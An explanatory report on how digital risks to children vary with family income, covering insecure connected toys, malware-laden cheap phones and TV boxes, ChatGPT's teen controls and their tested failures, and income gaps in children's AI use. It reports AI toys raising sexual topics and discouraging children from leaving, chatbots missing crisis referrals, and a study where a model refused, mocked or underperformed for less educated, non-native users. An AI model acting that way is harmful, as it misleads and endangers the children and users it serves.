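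CloudPets were soft toys that let a child at home and a parent at work send each other voice messages. *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed*, by the security researcher Troy Hunt, reports that the customer database was accessible on the internet without a password over Christmas 2016. Two people tried to warn the manufacturer, Spiral Toys, without success. Intruders then deleted the databases and left ransom demands. Spiral Toys didn't notify parents, and when the story came out, it denied that anyone had stolen recordings and called the matter "a very minimal issue".

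A careful parent could have made a CloudPets account a little safer by choosing a long password. CloudPets accepted passwords of a single letter, and its tutorial used "qwe". But anyone who had a recording's web address could play it without logging in. One of the exposed accounts belonged to a man attending a security workshop Hunt was teaching. Spiral Toys' stock was almost worthless by then, so families had little hope of a fix.

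The My Friend Cayla doll sent children's questions over the internet to get answers. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Connected toys violate European consumer law* (2016) reported that anyone with a mobile phone could take control of the doll and listen or talk through it. The manufacturer could have prevented this by adding a button that the owner had to press to connect a phone. The Council advised parents who kept the doll to switch it off after use, but acknowledged that a child might switch it on again.

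Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), banned Cayla as a concealed surveillance device. The ban stopped sales without any parent having to understand Bluetooth, but families who already owned the doll lost the money they had spent on it. The European consumer organisation BEUC complained in *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* (2017) that buyers would struggle to get compensation. Cayla was not a budget toy, as it cost £75 in London (Fortune, 2017), but losing that amount is harder on a family with less money.

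### Malware on phones and TV boxes

The US Lifeline programme helps people on low incomes pay for phone and internet service. Assurance Wireless, a carrier in the programme, sold an Android phone, the UMX U683CL, for $35. After users complained in October 2019, the security company Malwarebytes bought one and examined it.

Malwarebytes (2020) found that the phone's updating app installed other apps without asking. The Settings app contained malware that could install more malware, and deleting Settings would have made the phone unusable. The phone's maker, Unimax, denied that the apps were malicious but changed the software, and Malwarebytes confirmed in February 2020 that the pre-installed malware was gone. Malwarebytes had a commercial interest in the finding because it sells protection against such software, but Unimax's fix suggests that there was a real problem. That July, *We found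 yet another phone with pre-installed malware* (Malwarebytes, 2020) described similar problems on a second model linked to the same carrier.

Some coverage, including ITPro's *FCC is supplying malware-loaded phones to low-income users*, blamed the government. The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees Lifeline, told MeriTalk that the law forbids spending the programme's money on handsets, so the subsidy paid only for the service. ITPro also mentions earlier research that found known malware in pre-installed apps, mostly on low-end phones. That research is better evidence of a link between malware and price than one carrier's phone.

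TV boxes have caused trouble on a far larger scale. BadBox 2.0 was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) warned that criminals had infected TV boxes, projectors and digital picture frames before sale or during set-up. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reported over 10 million infected devices, none with Google's security certification. A case study by Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes the targeted devices as mainly low-cost.

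Criminals used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to the families' internet connections. A stranger's attempt to break into an account could then appear to come from the family's home. The EFF, a digital rights group, warned that this could get the owner into trouble with the authorities. But advertisers probably lost most of the money, and nobody has counted how many households were harmed beyond having a slower connection.

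The FBI told people to be suspicious of unknown brands and uncertified devices, and to monitor the traffic on their home network. Someone who sees the warning before buying can follow the first part, but few parents of any income could monitor their network traffic.

Even a certified box could be infected. In November 2026, Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) accused the manufacturer Videostrong of deliberately building and running a backdoor for profit. *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (Arntz, 2026) explains that the boxes passed Google's tests because the malicious code loaded only after the first start-up. The code reinstalls itself if the owner deletes it. Google has banned Videostrong from making certified devices and helped take down its servers, but the backdoor is still in the boxes. Owners have to ask the seller for clean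 software or a replacement, and Google hasn't published a full list of affected models.

Taking down a botnet may not end it. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (2026) describes BadBox 3.0, a successor to the network targeted by a Google lawsuit a year earlier, as the largest advertising fraud ever disclosed.

Some risky products appeal to poorer buyers despite a high upfront price. *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (Krebs, 2025) describes the Superbox, which cost nearly $400 on the websites of large American retailers and required software that relayed strangers' internet traffic. Its website promoted one-time purchases in a post titled "Cheap Cable TV for Low Income". A single $400 payment may look cheaper to a family struggling with a monthly cable bill, so a study limited to low-priced devices would miss products like this.

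### What changed when makers had to fix the passwords?

Factory passwords are the clearest case of governments moving a security job from owners to manufacturers. Many cameras, video recorders and routers used to ship with the same username and password, often "admin" or similar for both. In 2016 malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of devices across the internet by trying about 60 common pairs. That October, attackers used hijacked devices to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for hours.

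Owners could have stopped Mirai by changing their passwords, but most didn't know that a camera needed one. Some cameras had built-in passwords that even an owner who knew about the problem couldn't change.

Since April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required any password on a consumer device to be unique to that device or set by the owner. This helps a mother who never opens the manual as much as one who works in computer security. The Act also makes manufacturers state how long they will provide security updates, but sets no minimum. To benefit from that rule, a buyer has to find the end date, understand it and be able to afford a phone with a later date.

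The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring secure default settings and, for most products, at least five years of security updates, which would help with the $100 phone in the invented example. Most of its duties don't apply until December 2027.

Nobody seems to have published a count of hijacked devices in British homes before and after the ban, so its effect on infections is unknown. Any effect may be slow to appear, since people keep using old cameras for years. A password rule would have done little in the other cases. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that Cayla's wireless connection had no password. The open CloudPets database was on a company server, and Videostrong installed the backdoor itself.

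### What did the AI toys say?

AI toys have all the security problems of earlier connected toys, and they can also say something harmful to the child. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They chose four toys but could test only three because the fourth couldn't stay online long enough, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

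Murray and colleagues, quoted by FlowingData (2025), write that one toy discussed "very adult sexual topics" at length and introduced ideas the testers hadn't brought up. Two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving when they said they had to go. Parents had few controls to help with this, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

One of the toys was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* describes PIRG's evidence that the bear, which ran on an OpenAI model, defined the word "kink" and explained how to light a match, though it added that matches were for grown-ups. After PIRG's report, FoloToy withdrew Kumma and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models, but FoloToy soon resumed sales after what it called a safety review.

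The protections that OpenAI built for teenagers don't apply to a toy like this. The child isn't logged in to ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't predict the child's age, and a parent has no account to link. The toy's maker has to add its own safeguards, and a parent has no easy way to check them.

Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested three other products, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, on accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable", partly because all three had features that encouraged emotional attachment. Some AI toys also listen constantly.

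Supervision may work better with an AI toy than with a phone, because a parent in the same room can hear what the toy says. But an adult has to be in the room, and part of the appeal of a toy that talks back is that it keeps a child busy while the adult does something else. PIRG wants companies to disclose which AI model a toy uses and to let outside researchers test the toy before it goes on sale, neither of which would take up a parent's time.

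These tests don't show that cheaper AI toys are worse. Neither organisation set out to compare toys by price or find out which families buy them. Since a small company can now rent a chatbot instead of building one, much cheaper toys are likely, and those would be worth testing separately.

### Do richer homes have more to lose?

Richer families could face more risk overall, even if each of their devices is safer, because they can afford more tablets, cameras and talking dolls, and each one adds some risk.

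In an invented example, a richer home has 20 connected devices, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. A poorer home has five, each with a 4% chance. If the chances are independent, the likelihood that at least one device is compromised is:

Richer home: 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

Poorer home: 1 − 0.96⁵ = 0.18

If a poorer home has a quarter as many devices as a richer one, the two face equal risk only when each device in the poorer home is about four times as dangerous. Nobody has measured the number of devices or the danger of each well enough to say which home is at greater risk. Real cases help little, because almost no one recorded who the buyers were.

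| Product | Known scale | What is known about buyers' income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTech toys | 4.9 million parent accounts and 6.4 million child profiles | No figures | VTech |
| CloudPets | 821,296 accounts, with about 2.2 million voice recordings | No figures | Hunt |
| My Friend Cayla | No count | No figures; the German regulator chose not to ask shops who had bought it | Bundesnetzagentur |
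| UMX phone | No count | Sold through a programme for low-income Americans | Malwarebytes; MeriTalk |
| BadBox 2.0 devices | Over 10 million | No figures, but mostly low-cost devices | Google; Claremont Graduate University |
| Videostrong TV boxes | 1.3 million | No figures | Arntz |

The German regulator had a good reason not to collect names, since it didn't want to take action against parents. But as a result, nobody can work out which families had the doll.

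The opposite hypothesis, that poorer families face less risk because they own fewer devices, seems most plausible for toys. Many of them would have hesitated over a £75 doll or a $99 AI bear. It is weaker for phones and TV boxes, where malware has mostly turned up on cheaper models. Pew also found that young children in lower-income American homes are more likely to have their own smartphone than those in richer homes.

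Device counts also don't measure what happens after a device is found to be infected. A family with money to spare can replace the TV box right away. Malwarebytes advised owners of the $35 phone to remove the app that kept installing others, but that app was the only way to update the phone's operating system. Until Unimax fixed the software, anyone who couldn't afford another phone had to choose between keeping the unwanted apps and losing the updates.

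## What must a parent do to make AI chatbots safer today?

ChatGPT automatically limits what a teenager sees if OpenAI knows or guesses that the user is under 18. A parent still has to link their account to the teenager's to get alerts or block the app at night. Other chatbots have different rules, so a family whose children use several has to learn each set.

### How ChatGPT's protections changed in a year

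The stronger content filters that OpenAI introduced with parental controls in September 2025 at first required a linked parent account. They covered roleplay, graphic content, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

By January 2026, when it introduced age prediction, OpenAI was applying similar limits without requiring a parent to link accounts. The software predicts age from signals including the user's stated age and when and how they use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

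ChatGPT for Teens followed in August. It added homework reminders, break reminders and Study Hours, a period when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints and asks questions. It covers both free and paid personal accounts, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

OpenAI also announced alerts about eating disorders that day, but they didn't start until 10 September. Common Sense Media found that the company hadn't told parents when new features went live, so a parent who linked accounts in August to get those alerts couldn't have known they weren't working yet.

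The table shows what a teenager who gave a true age gets now.

| Protection | No linked parent | Linked parent who changes nothing | Linked parent who adjusts the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on sensitive content | On | On | On, unless the parent turns them off |
| Homework and break reminders | On | On | On |
| Alerts about serious concerns | None | On | On |
| Quiet Hours | Only if the teenager sets them | Off | On at the times the parent chooses |
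| Study Hours | Only if the teenager sets them | Off | On at the times the parent chooses |
| Chats kept out of AI training | Only if the teenager opts out | No | Yes, if the parent opts out |

*Sources: OpenAI; Common Sense Media.*

A parent who links accounts but changes no settings gains only the alerts. This may also leave their teenager with less privacy, because OpenAI uses teenagers' chats for training unless someone opts out, and the teenager can't change the settings the parent manages while the accounts are linked.

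OpenAI gives a linked parent 11 settings. One, the content filter, starts in the safer position. Seven others, which make features available or permit training, start switched on in most places. The remaining three (Quiet Hours, Study Hours and a general switch for the tutoring mode) start switched off.

Parents need some knowledge to choose well among parental controls. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* recommends turning off "Reference saved memories". Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Engadget that memory is one of the features that most encourage attachment to a chatbot. Even a parent worried about attachment could easily overlook this setting, because its name doesn't suggest the connection.

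Inviting a teenager to link ChatGPT accounts takes a parent six steps on the web, and the teenager then has to accept. Once the accounts are linked, a parent who finds the menus difficult can ask ChatGPT to change a setting and approve the change in the chat. That could help someone who writes Spanish more easily than they read an English menu, but parents can't change Quiet Hours or Study Hours this way.

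### How often does age prediction miss a child?

ChatGPT's age-prediction software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder, so at that rate the software would misjudge about 12 million of them. Some of those minors will still get the teen version because they gave their true age.

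The error rate is probably higher among children who lie about their age, because the software relies partly on the age they give. That would help explain why none of Common Sense Media's test accounts with a stated age of 19 moved to the teen version. If the software had a 12% chance of missing each account, it would miss three in a row only about once in 600 attempts.

Either the test accounts were unusually hard to judge, because they were new and run by adults, or the software misses far more than 12% of the children who enter an adult's birth date. OpenAI could show which is true by publishing the software's error rate for those children.

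A parent who discovers the problem can't correct the age. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that only the teenager can complete the age check, which may require a selfie or an identity document. The option also doesn't appear in the settings menu for accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult. It may be simpler for the boy to open a new account with his real birth date, if he agrees to give up the old one.

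Mistakes can also affect families who have done everything right. If the software wrongly decides that a linked teenager has turned 18, the link ends, the alerts stop and the teen protections switch off. OpenAI notifies the parent and the teenager. The teenager then has to verify their age, and the parent may have to link the accounts again.

### Why didn't the alerts arrive?

For an assessment published in October 2026, Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. On the new linked accounts that received no alerts, testers played four teenagers in crisis. They included a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who asked for help planning her own suicide, and a 16-year-old hiding an eating disorder.

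The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit from the first few exchanges. Alerts did arrive in longer tests on two other accounts, where testers sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks.

| Accounts tested | Prompts | Prompts that warranted crisis help | Alerts | Time until alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts, after launch | Up to an hour of chat on each | Explicit disclosures in every chat | 0 | – |
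| One long-running account, before launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
| One long-running account, after launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour |

*Source: Common Sense Media.*

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a boy who has used ChatGPT for homework all year may not trigger an alert the first time he mentions suicide.

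OpenAI told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). A representative said that linking a parent and teenager can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting the teenager to a stranger (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). Once they are linked, the company aims to send alerts within an hour.

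The results fit both explanations fairly well. The long-running accounts had a history of sensitive chats, but they had also existed long enough for any set-up delay to end. Only the new accounts that had been linked for more than three hours can help distinguish between the explanations, and Common Sense Media doesn't say how many there were. It also didn't test an account with months of ordinary homework on it, so its warning about such accounts is an extrapolation. A better test would be to link that kind of account, wait a day and then disclose a crisis.

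A parent needs one timely alert rather than 251, so two alerts in 450 prompts from a single account don't mean that OpenAI missed 249 emergencies. The three-day delay before the launch is more worrying, as is the lack of further alerts while the testers went on discussing the same dangers.

Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a father who links accounts on the evening he becomes worried may get no alerts that night. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after reviewing the assessment, so before then he would have had no reason to expect it.

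### Alerts and families with little time

Alerts ought to be most useful to a parent who can't be there. Suppose a nurse who works nights links her account to her daughter's. If the alerts do depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, she may not learn of the trouble until it is well established, while a parent at home might have noticed the girl crying on the first evening.

The alerts that arrived also didn't give the time of the conversation, so the nurse, reading one at the end of her shift, couldn't tell whether her daughter had written to ChatGPT before dinner or at three in the morning. In Common Sense Media's tests, some AI mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure, and a phone call is harder to miss than an email. But those apps serve a narrower purpose, and ChatGPT has so many users that phoning parents as readily would probably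 cause many more false alarms.

More sensitive alerts wouldn't be safer for every child, because an alert goes to the adult who linked the account, and that adult may be the person the child fears. The 14-year-old in the test, for example, lived with an abusive father, and the testers had her write that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him.

### What ChatGPT told a child in crisis

A teenager with no linked parent depends on ChatGPT's replies. Psychiatrists had already identified 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical service. Testers sent these prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

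| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

*Source: Common Sense Media.*

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. It had missed almost as many before, and its referral rate fell by three percentage points, or about six prompts. OpenAI may also have updated the underlying model between the tests, so the teen version may not have caused the drop.

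The advice to tell an adult matters more for families with little capacity to supervise. After the launch, only 6% of the replies didn't mention a trusted adult, but 26% gave no crisis resource. So at least 20% of the replies pointed the child to an adult without giving a hotline or any medical help. That is good advice for a child with a parent in the next room, but a child who is alone until midnight or afraid of the adult at home also needs the hotline.

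The results varied by topic. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies gave some resource in both periods, but the share with a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The hotline share fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and alcohol.

ChatGPT's replies to the mental health prompts also became harder to read, even though they were about half as long. Their average reading level rose from roughly a 13-year-old's to a 15-year-old's. This could be a particular problem for children still learning English, though the testers didn't study them.

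Some protections that need no parent worked well. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in the main set of prompts, although it sometimes played along with less direct prompts, such as a jealous partner's question. It wouldn't give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum calorie target or help her hide her behaviour from her mother, and it repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor. The clinicians who reviewed the replies judged much of the content sound.

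### Can the assessment be trusted?

Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it rates, as ABC News noted. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests, acknowledges this funding in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) and says it has complete editorial control. The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors.

The institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work. If OpenAI's funding had influenced the verdict, it should have made it milder. Money from OpenAI's competitors could have made it harsher, but Common Sense Media doesn't seem hostile to OpenAI. One of its directors called the parental controls "a good starting point" in 2025, and the two organisations later backed a joint proposal on young people's AI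 safety.

The assessment's methods are a better reason for caution, because all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area and the institute didn't calculate how often its testers agreed when they scored the same reply. The simplest findings, such as whether an alert arrived, depend least on the testers' judgement. Anyone with two accounts could repeat the alert test in a day.

### When a parent thinks a control is on

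Parents who set up every parental control can still be misled. During Study Hours, ChatGPT puts "@study" at the start of each message, and a teenager who deletes it once gets ordinary ChatGPT for the rest of that chat. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Even with the tutoring mode on, it often offered a button marked "Show me the answer".

Quiet Hours worked better. It shut ChatGPT down completely for the scheduled period, unless the teenager changed the phone's time zone. To prevent that, a parent has to think of locking the phone's clock with a separate control, if the phone has one.

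Break reminders don't require a parent to do anything, but testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in very long chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time spent chatting in an evening, so a teenager who keeps starting new chats may never see one.

A false sense of security could make an attentive parent less careful. A father who sets Study Hours from four to six may stop asking to see his son's working, while a father who never set them still knows he has to ask. A mother who gets no alerts for a month could take that as a sign that her daughter is well and check on her less. Nobody seems to have measured whether parents of chatbot users relax in this way, but Common Sense Media has warned of "false confidence".

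ChatGPT itself causes some of the confusion. It told one tester on a linked account that it wouldn't contact their parents, although alerts were on. A parent who saw that reply might reasonably conclude that the alerts were off. Changes to the controls can also be slow to take effect. The Family Online Safety Institute found delays when it tested the first version of the controls in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, and OpenAI still warns that some changes apply only to new conversations.

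### What do the other chatbots require?

In 2025, Google opened its chatbot Gemini to children under 13 through accounts that parents manage with Family Link, its free supervision app. Gemini was available unless a parent switched it off, so even parents who had already set up Family Link had to act again to keep the chatbot away from their child. Common Sense Media, on its *Youth AI Safety Institute* page, rates the under-13 version "High Risk".

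Meta treats its general assistant, Meta AI, differently from the AI characters on its apps, which have their own personalities. In October 2025, it announced that parents would be able to turn off a teenager's private chats with the characters. In January 2026, it decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. The suspension protected families whether or not they used the parental controls. Teenagers could still use Meta AI.

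Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s doesn't need a parent either, but whoever buys the bankrupt company could change the product.

Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so there is no teen version and no parent account to link. A parent who knows the rule can tell a 15-year-old not to use it. But if the 15-year-old claims to be 18 and the company doesn't notice, he gets a product designed for adults, with no parental controls.

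### How much would one family have to manage?

Suppose a 15-year-old uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. To supervise all three through the companies' own tools, a parent needs a separate account with each of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and so does the teenager. That makes six accounts and three links between parent and teenager. A second teenager who uses the same chatbots makes it nine accounts and six links. Claude and Character.AI add no links, but the parent has to know their rules and notice if a child gets round them.

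Controls on an account don't help when the child isn't signed in to it. In August, Common Sense Media listed open questions that included how well OpenAI detects teenagers who use ChatGPT while logged out. If the 15-year-old has a phone, a tablet and a school laptop, closing that gap also means setting up controls on each device, and only the school may be able to change the laptop's settings.

A parent who doesn't read English may also struggle because some of the information on OpenAI's pages for other languages is in English. The Spanish help page, *Controles parentales en ChatGPT*, had a translated title but an English summary. On its German site, OpenAI published the announcement of ChatGPT for Teens in English. The Chinese version of the parental controls announcement has a translated title, but its July 2026 update about alerts when a linked teenager is banned for violent activity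 is in English.

Translation tools, including ChatGPT, can help a parent read a web page. An alert about self-harm is more urgent, and OpenAI doesn't say in its instructions for parents which language the alert will arrive in. With three companies involved, a parent may also get good instructions in Vietnamese from one and none from another.

### How many parents have linked accounts?

OpenAI hasn't published how many teenagers have a linked parent, and neither Google nor Meta seems to have done so for its chatbot controls. The best available guide is social media, where 0.7% of minors on Snapchat and fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had a linked parent. Of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, about 700,000 would have a linked parent at Snapchat's rate and fewer than 10 million at Instagram's. At least 90 million would have nobody to receive an alert.

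Real uptake could be higher, because the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have been widely publicized, or lower, because many parents don't know that their child uses a chatbot. OpenAI must know the number, since it has to know which accounts are linked to send an alert. It could publish separate figures for free and paid accounts, which would give outsiders a first rough idea of whether uptake differs by income.

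## Are AI risks already greater in lower-resourced households?

Poorer American children are more likely than richer ones to talk to AI about their feelings, and poorer teenagers are more likely to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot. They may therefore run into a chatbot's failures more often, even if every child uses the same one. Nobody seems to have published figures on harm by income, so we don't know whether poorer children are more likely to be harmed.

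### Who relies on AI most?

McClain and colleagues found that in autumn 2025, 20% of US teenagers in households with incomes under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The share was 15% in households with incomes from $30,000 to just under $75,000, which is statistically similar to the 20%, and 7% in households with incomes of $75,000 or more.

These figures don't show how many teenagers are learning less, because a girl who asks ChatGPT to explain every algebra problem and a girl who copies its answers could both say they do most of their schoolwork with its help. The gap by race is about as large as the gap by income. The share was 18% among Black teenagers, 16% among Hispanic teenagers and 6% among white teenagers. The published results don't separate the effects of race and income.

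Common Sense Media's survey of 9- to 17-year-olds covers more uses of AI, and the poorest and richest groups differed on only some of them.

| Child's answer | Under $50,000 | $100,000 or more | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI for fun | 88% | 89% | No |
| Uses AI for help with schoolwork | 83% | 87% | No |
| Has asked AI about their health or body | 65% | 48% | Yes |
| Has practised conversations or social skills with AI | 54% | 30% | Yes |
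| Has discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 49% | 28% | Yes |
| Shows at least one sign of dependency | 34% | 22% | Yes |
| A chatbot showed or told them something that wasn't OK | 19% | 13% | No |
| A chatbot told them where to get mental health support | 39% | 15% | Yes |

*Source: Common Sense Media. The last two rows cover children who had used a chatbot, and the others cover all children who used AI.*

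Poorer and richer children were about equally likely to use AI for fun and homework, but they differed in how likely they were to seek advice about themselves. Race explains little of the gap in discussing feelings with AI, because the share who did so was 35% among white children, 37% among Black children and 45% among Hispanic children, all below the 49% in the poorest group.

"Dependency" is a strong word for what the survey measured. It counted a child as showing a sign of dependency if they agreed with at least one of three statements: that a month without AI would be hard, that homework was difficult to start or finish without it, or that AI sometimes understood them better than most people did. Similar shares of poorer and richer children said a month without AI would be hard (22% and 18%), so about two-thirds of the overall gap comes from children who didn't say this but agreed with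 one of the other statements. A child who can't start homework without AI may depend on it too much, or may have nobody else to ask.

The difference in seeing something that wasn't OK could be due to chance. It also depends on what each child thinks is OK.

### Why do poorer children confide in AI more?

One possible reason is that poorer children have less supervision. But in the same survey, they were more likely than richer children to say that a parent had talked with them about AI safety. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, although a parent who has had that talk may still be at work when the child is upset. Neither survey recorded parents' working hours.

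Another possibility is that poorer families have fewer people to turn to. Richer parents can more easily pay for a counsellor or a tutor, and the largest gaps were in the uses where another person might have helped. Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings if they had the choice. In both the poorest and the richest group, 56% chose a trusted adult, while 7% of the poorest and 4% of the richest chose a chatbot. Poorer children don't seem to prefer chatbots to people, so many may be using AI because the person they would rather talk to isn't available. Common Sense Media didn't test this directly by asking whether the children had a counsellor or an adult with time to talk.

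Parents' choices could also matter, since the poorest parents in the Pew survey were the most willing to let a teenager get emotional support from a chatbot. But the gap between the poorest and richest parents was only 12 percentage points, compared with 21 points for children's use. The surveys covered different ages and income brackets, however. Parents in the middle group were no more accepting than the richest, yet 35% of middle-income children had discussed their feelings with AI. Some parents may accept this use only because their child already does it.

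Loneliness probably matters too. Among AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time, 45% had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of the others. Common Sense Media doesn't report loneliness by income. In Britain, Internet Matters found in *Me, Myself & AI* (2025) that 23% of vulnerable children who used chatbots did so because they had no one else to talk to, compared with 12% of all child users. The report defined vulnerability by special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help, not by income.

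Confiding in a chatbot can also help a child find support. Chatbots had told 39% of the poorest children who used them where to get mental health support, compared with 15% of the richest. This gap is proportionally wider than the gap in discussing feelings, perhaps because poorer children bring up more serious problems.

### The same failures, met more often

Chatbots often fail teenagers who confide in them, whatever their parents earn. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers. Twelve US clinicians helped design the test, another AI model played the teenagers, and an AI judge scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. When the researchers told the chatbots the user's age and instructed them to focus on safety, the failure rate fell to 24.9%.

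This instruction reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and to self-harm about 75% of the time. A boy who signed up as a 19-year-old wouldn't benefit even from this, because the company has to know his age to give the instruction.

Suppose a chatbot fails 25% of the children who discuss their feelings with it, regardless of income. By Common Sense Media's figures, it would fail about 12 in every 100 of the poorest children who use AI and 7 in every 100 of the richest. Poorer children would face 1.75 times the risk, even though the chatbot protected them equally well in each conversation, because more of them discuss their feelings with it. The real ratio could be higher or lower, since children who confide in a chatbot every night face more risk than those who did so once.

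In simulations by Mock and colleagues, more than 90% of the chatbots became more likely to fail on emotional dependence after a simulated teenager turned down a suggestion to get outside help. A teenager whose family can't afford a therapist has more reason to turn that suggestion down. The simulations didn't vary family income, so they can't show how often this happens.

These studies probably overstate how often the official apps fail, because they tested the chatbots through APIs, the connections that other companies use to build products on an AI model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares the API and public versions of five chatbots. Through the API, both Claude and Grok directly answered a very high-risk question about firearms in all 100 attempts. In the public versions, Claude never answered it directly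 and Grok did so 16 times. A child who uses an AI toy or a little-known app may therefore get much weaker protection from the same model. There don't seem to be any figures on which families use such products most.

### Do less educated users get worse answers?

A chatbot can also treat two users differently when they ask the same question. In the best-known test of this, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three AI models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short description of the user before each one. Only the description changed, so the same question might come from a highly educated native English speaker or from someone with little schooling who was still learning English.

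All three models gave fewer correct answers on the misconceptions test when the user had less education or wasn't a native speaker, and the drop was largest when both were true. Claude Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no description of the user. Of its refusals to less educated users, 44% were condescending or mocking. It sometimes imitated broken English or told the user that a question was outside their life experience. It answered the same questions correctly for other users.

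These models are more than two years old, so the figures don't describe current chatbots. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the descriptions were artificial. Few people introduce themselves with a summary of their education, and some descriptions were close to caricature.

However, a user may not need to provide such a description. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that a user's race, gender and age influenced models' answers even when the only clues were in how the user wrote. For the same symptoms, models applied different standards of medical care to people of different ethnicities. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, links non-standard dialects to worse results on a wide range of tasks.

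The newer tests of fluency found smaller differences than the 2024 study might suggest. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help in more and less fluent English and compared the replies of 34 models. Spelling mistakes in the request mostly didn't carry over into the reply, but poor organisation and limited vocabulary did. One extra point for fluency, on a four-point scale, raised reply quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, depending on which aspect of fluency improved. If each point adds the same amount, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top on one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Someone weak on several aspects could lose more.

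Zhou and colleagues looked only at the first reply. A user can ask again, but that takes time, and the user has to realize that something is wrong. For spoken requests, *RedVox* (2026) reports that six of eight models treated non-native English speakers worse, but mostly by negligible amounts.

Direct tests of income are rarer. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) describes an audit of four models that explained maths and science to invented Indian and American students. Low-income and disabled students dominated the lowest-scoring tenth of results in every model. As in the 2024 study, the models received a profile of each student, whereas real pupils seldom tell a chatbot what their parents earn. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations could still pick up signs of low income, such as a shared bedroom or overdue rent. It would be worth testing whether such details change its explanations.

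### Does safety hold up in other languages?

The strongest models seem to be as safe in other languages as in English, at least on general tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives each model two safety scores from 0 to 1, one for English prompts alone and one for prompts split equally among four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both, but the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

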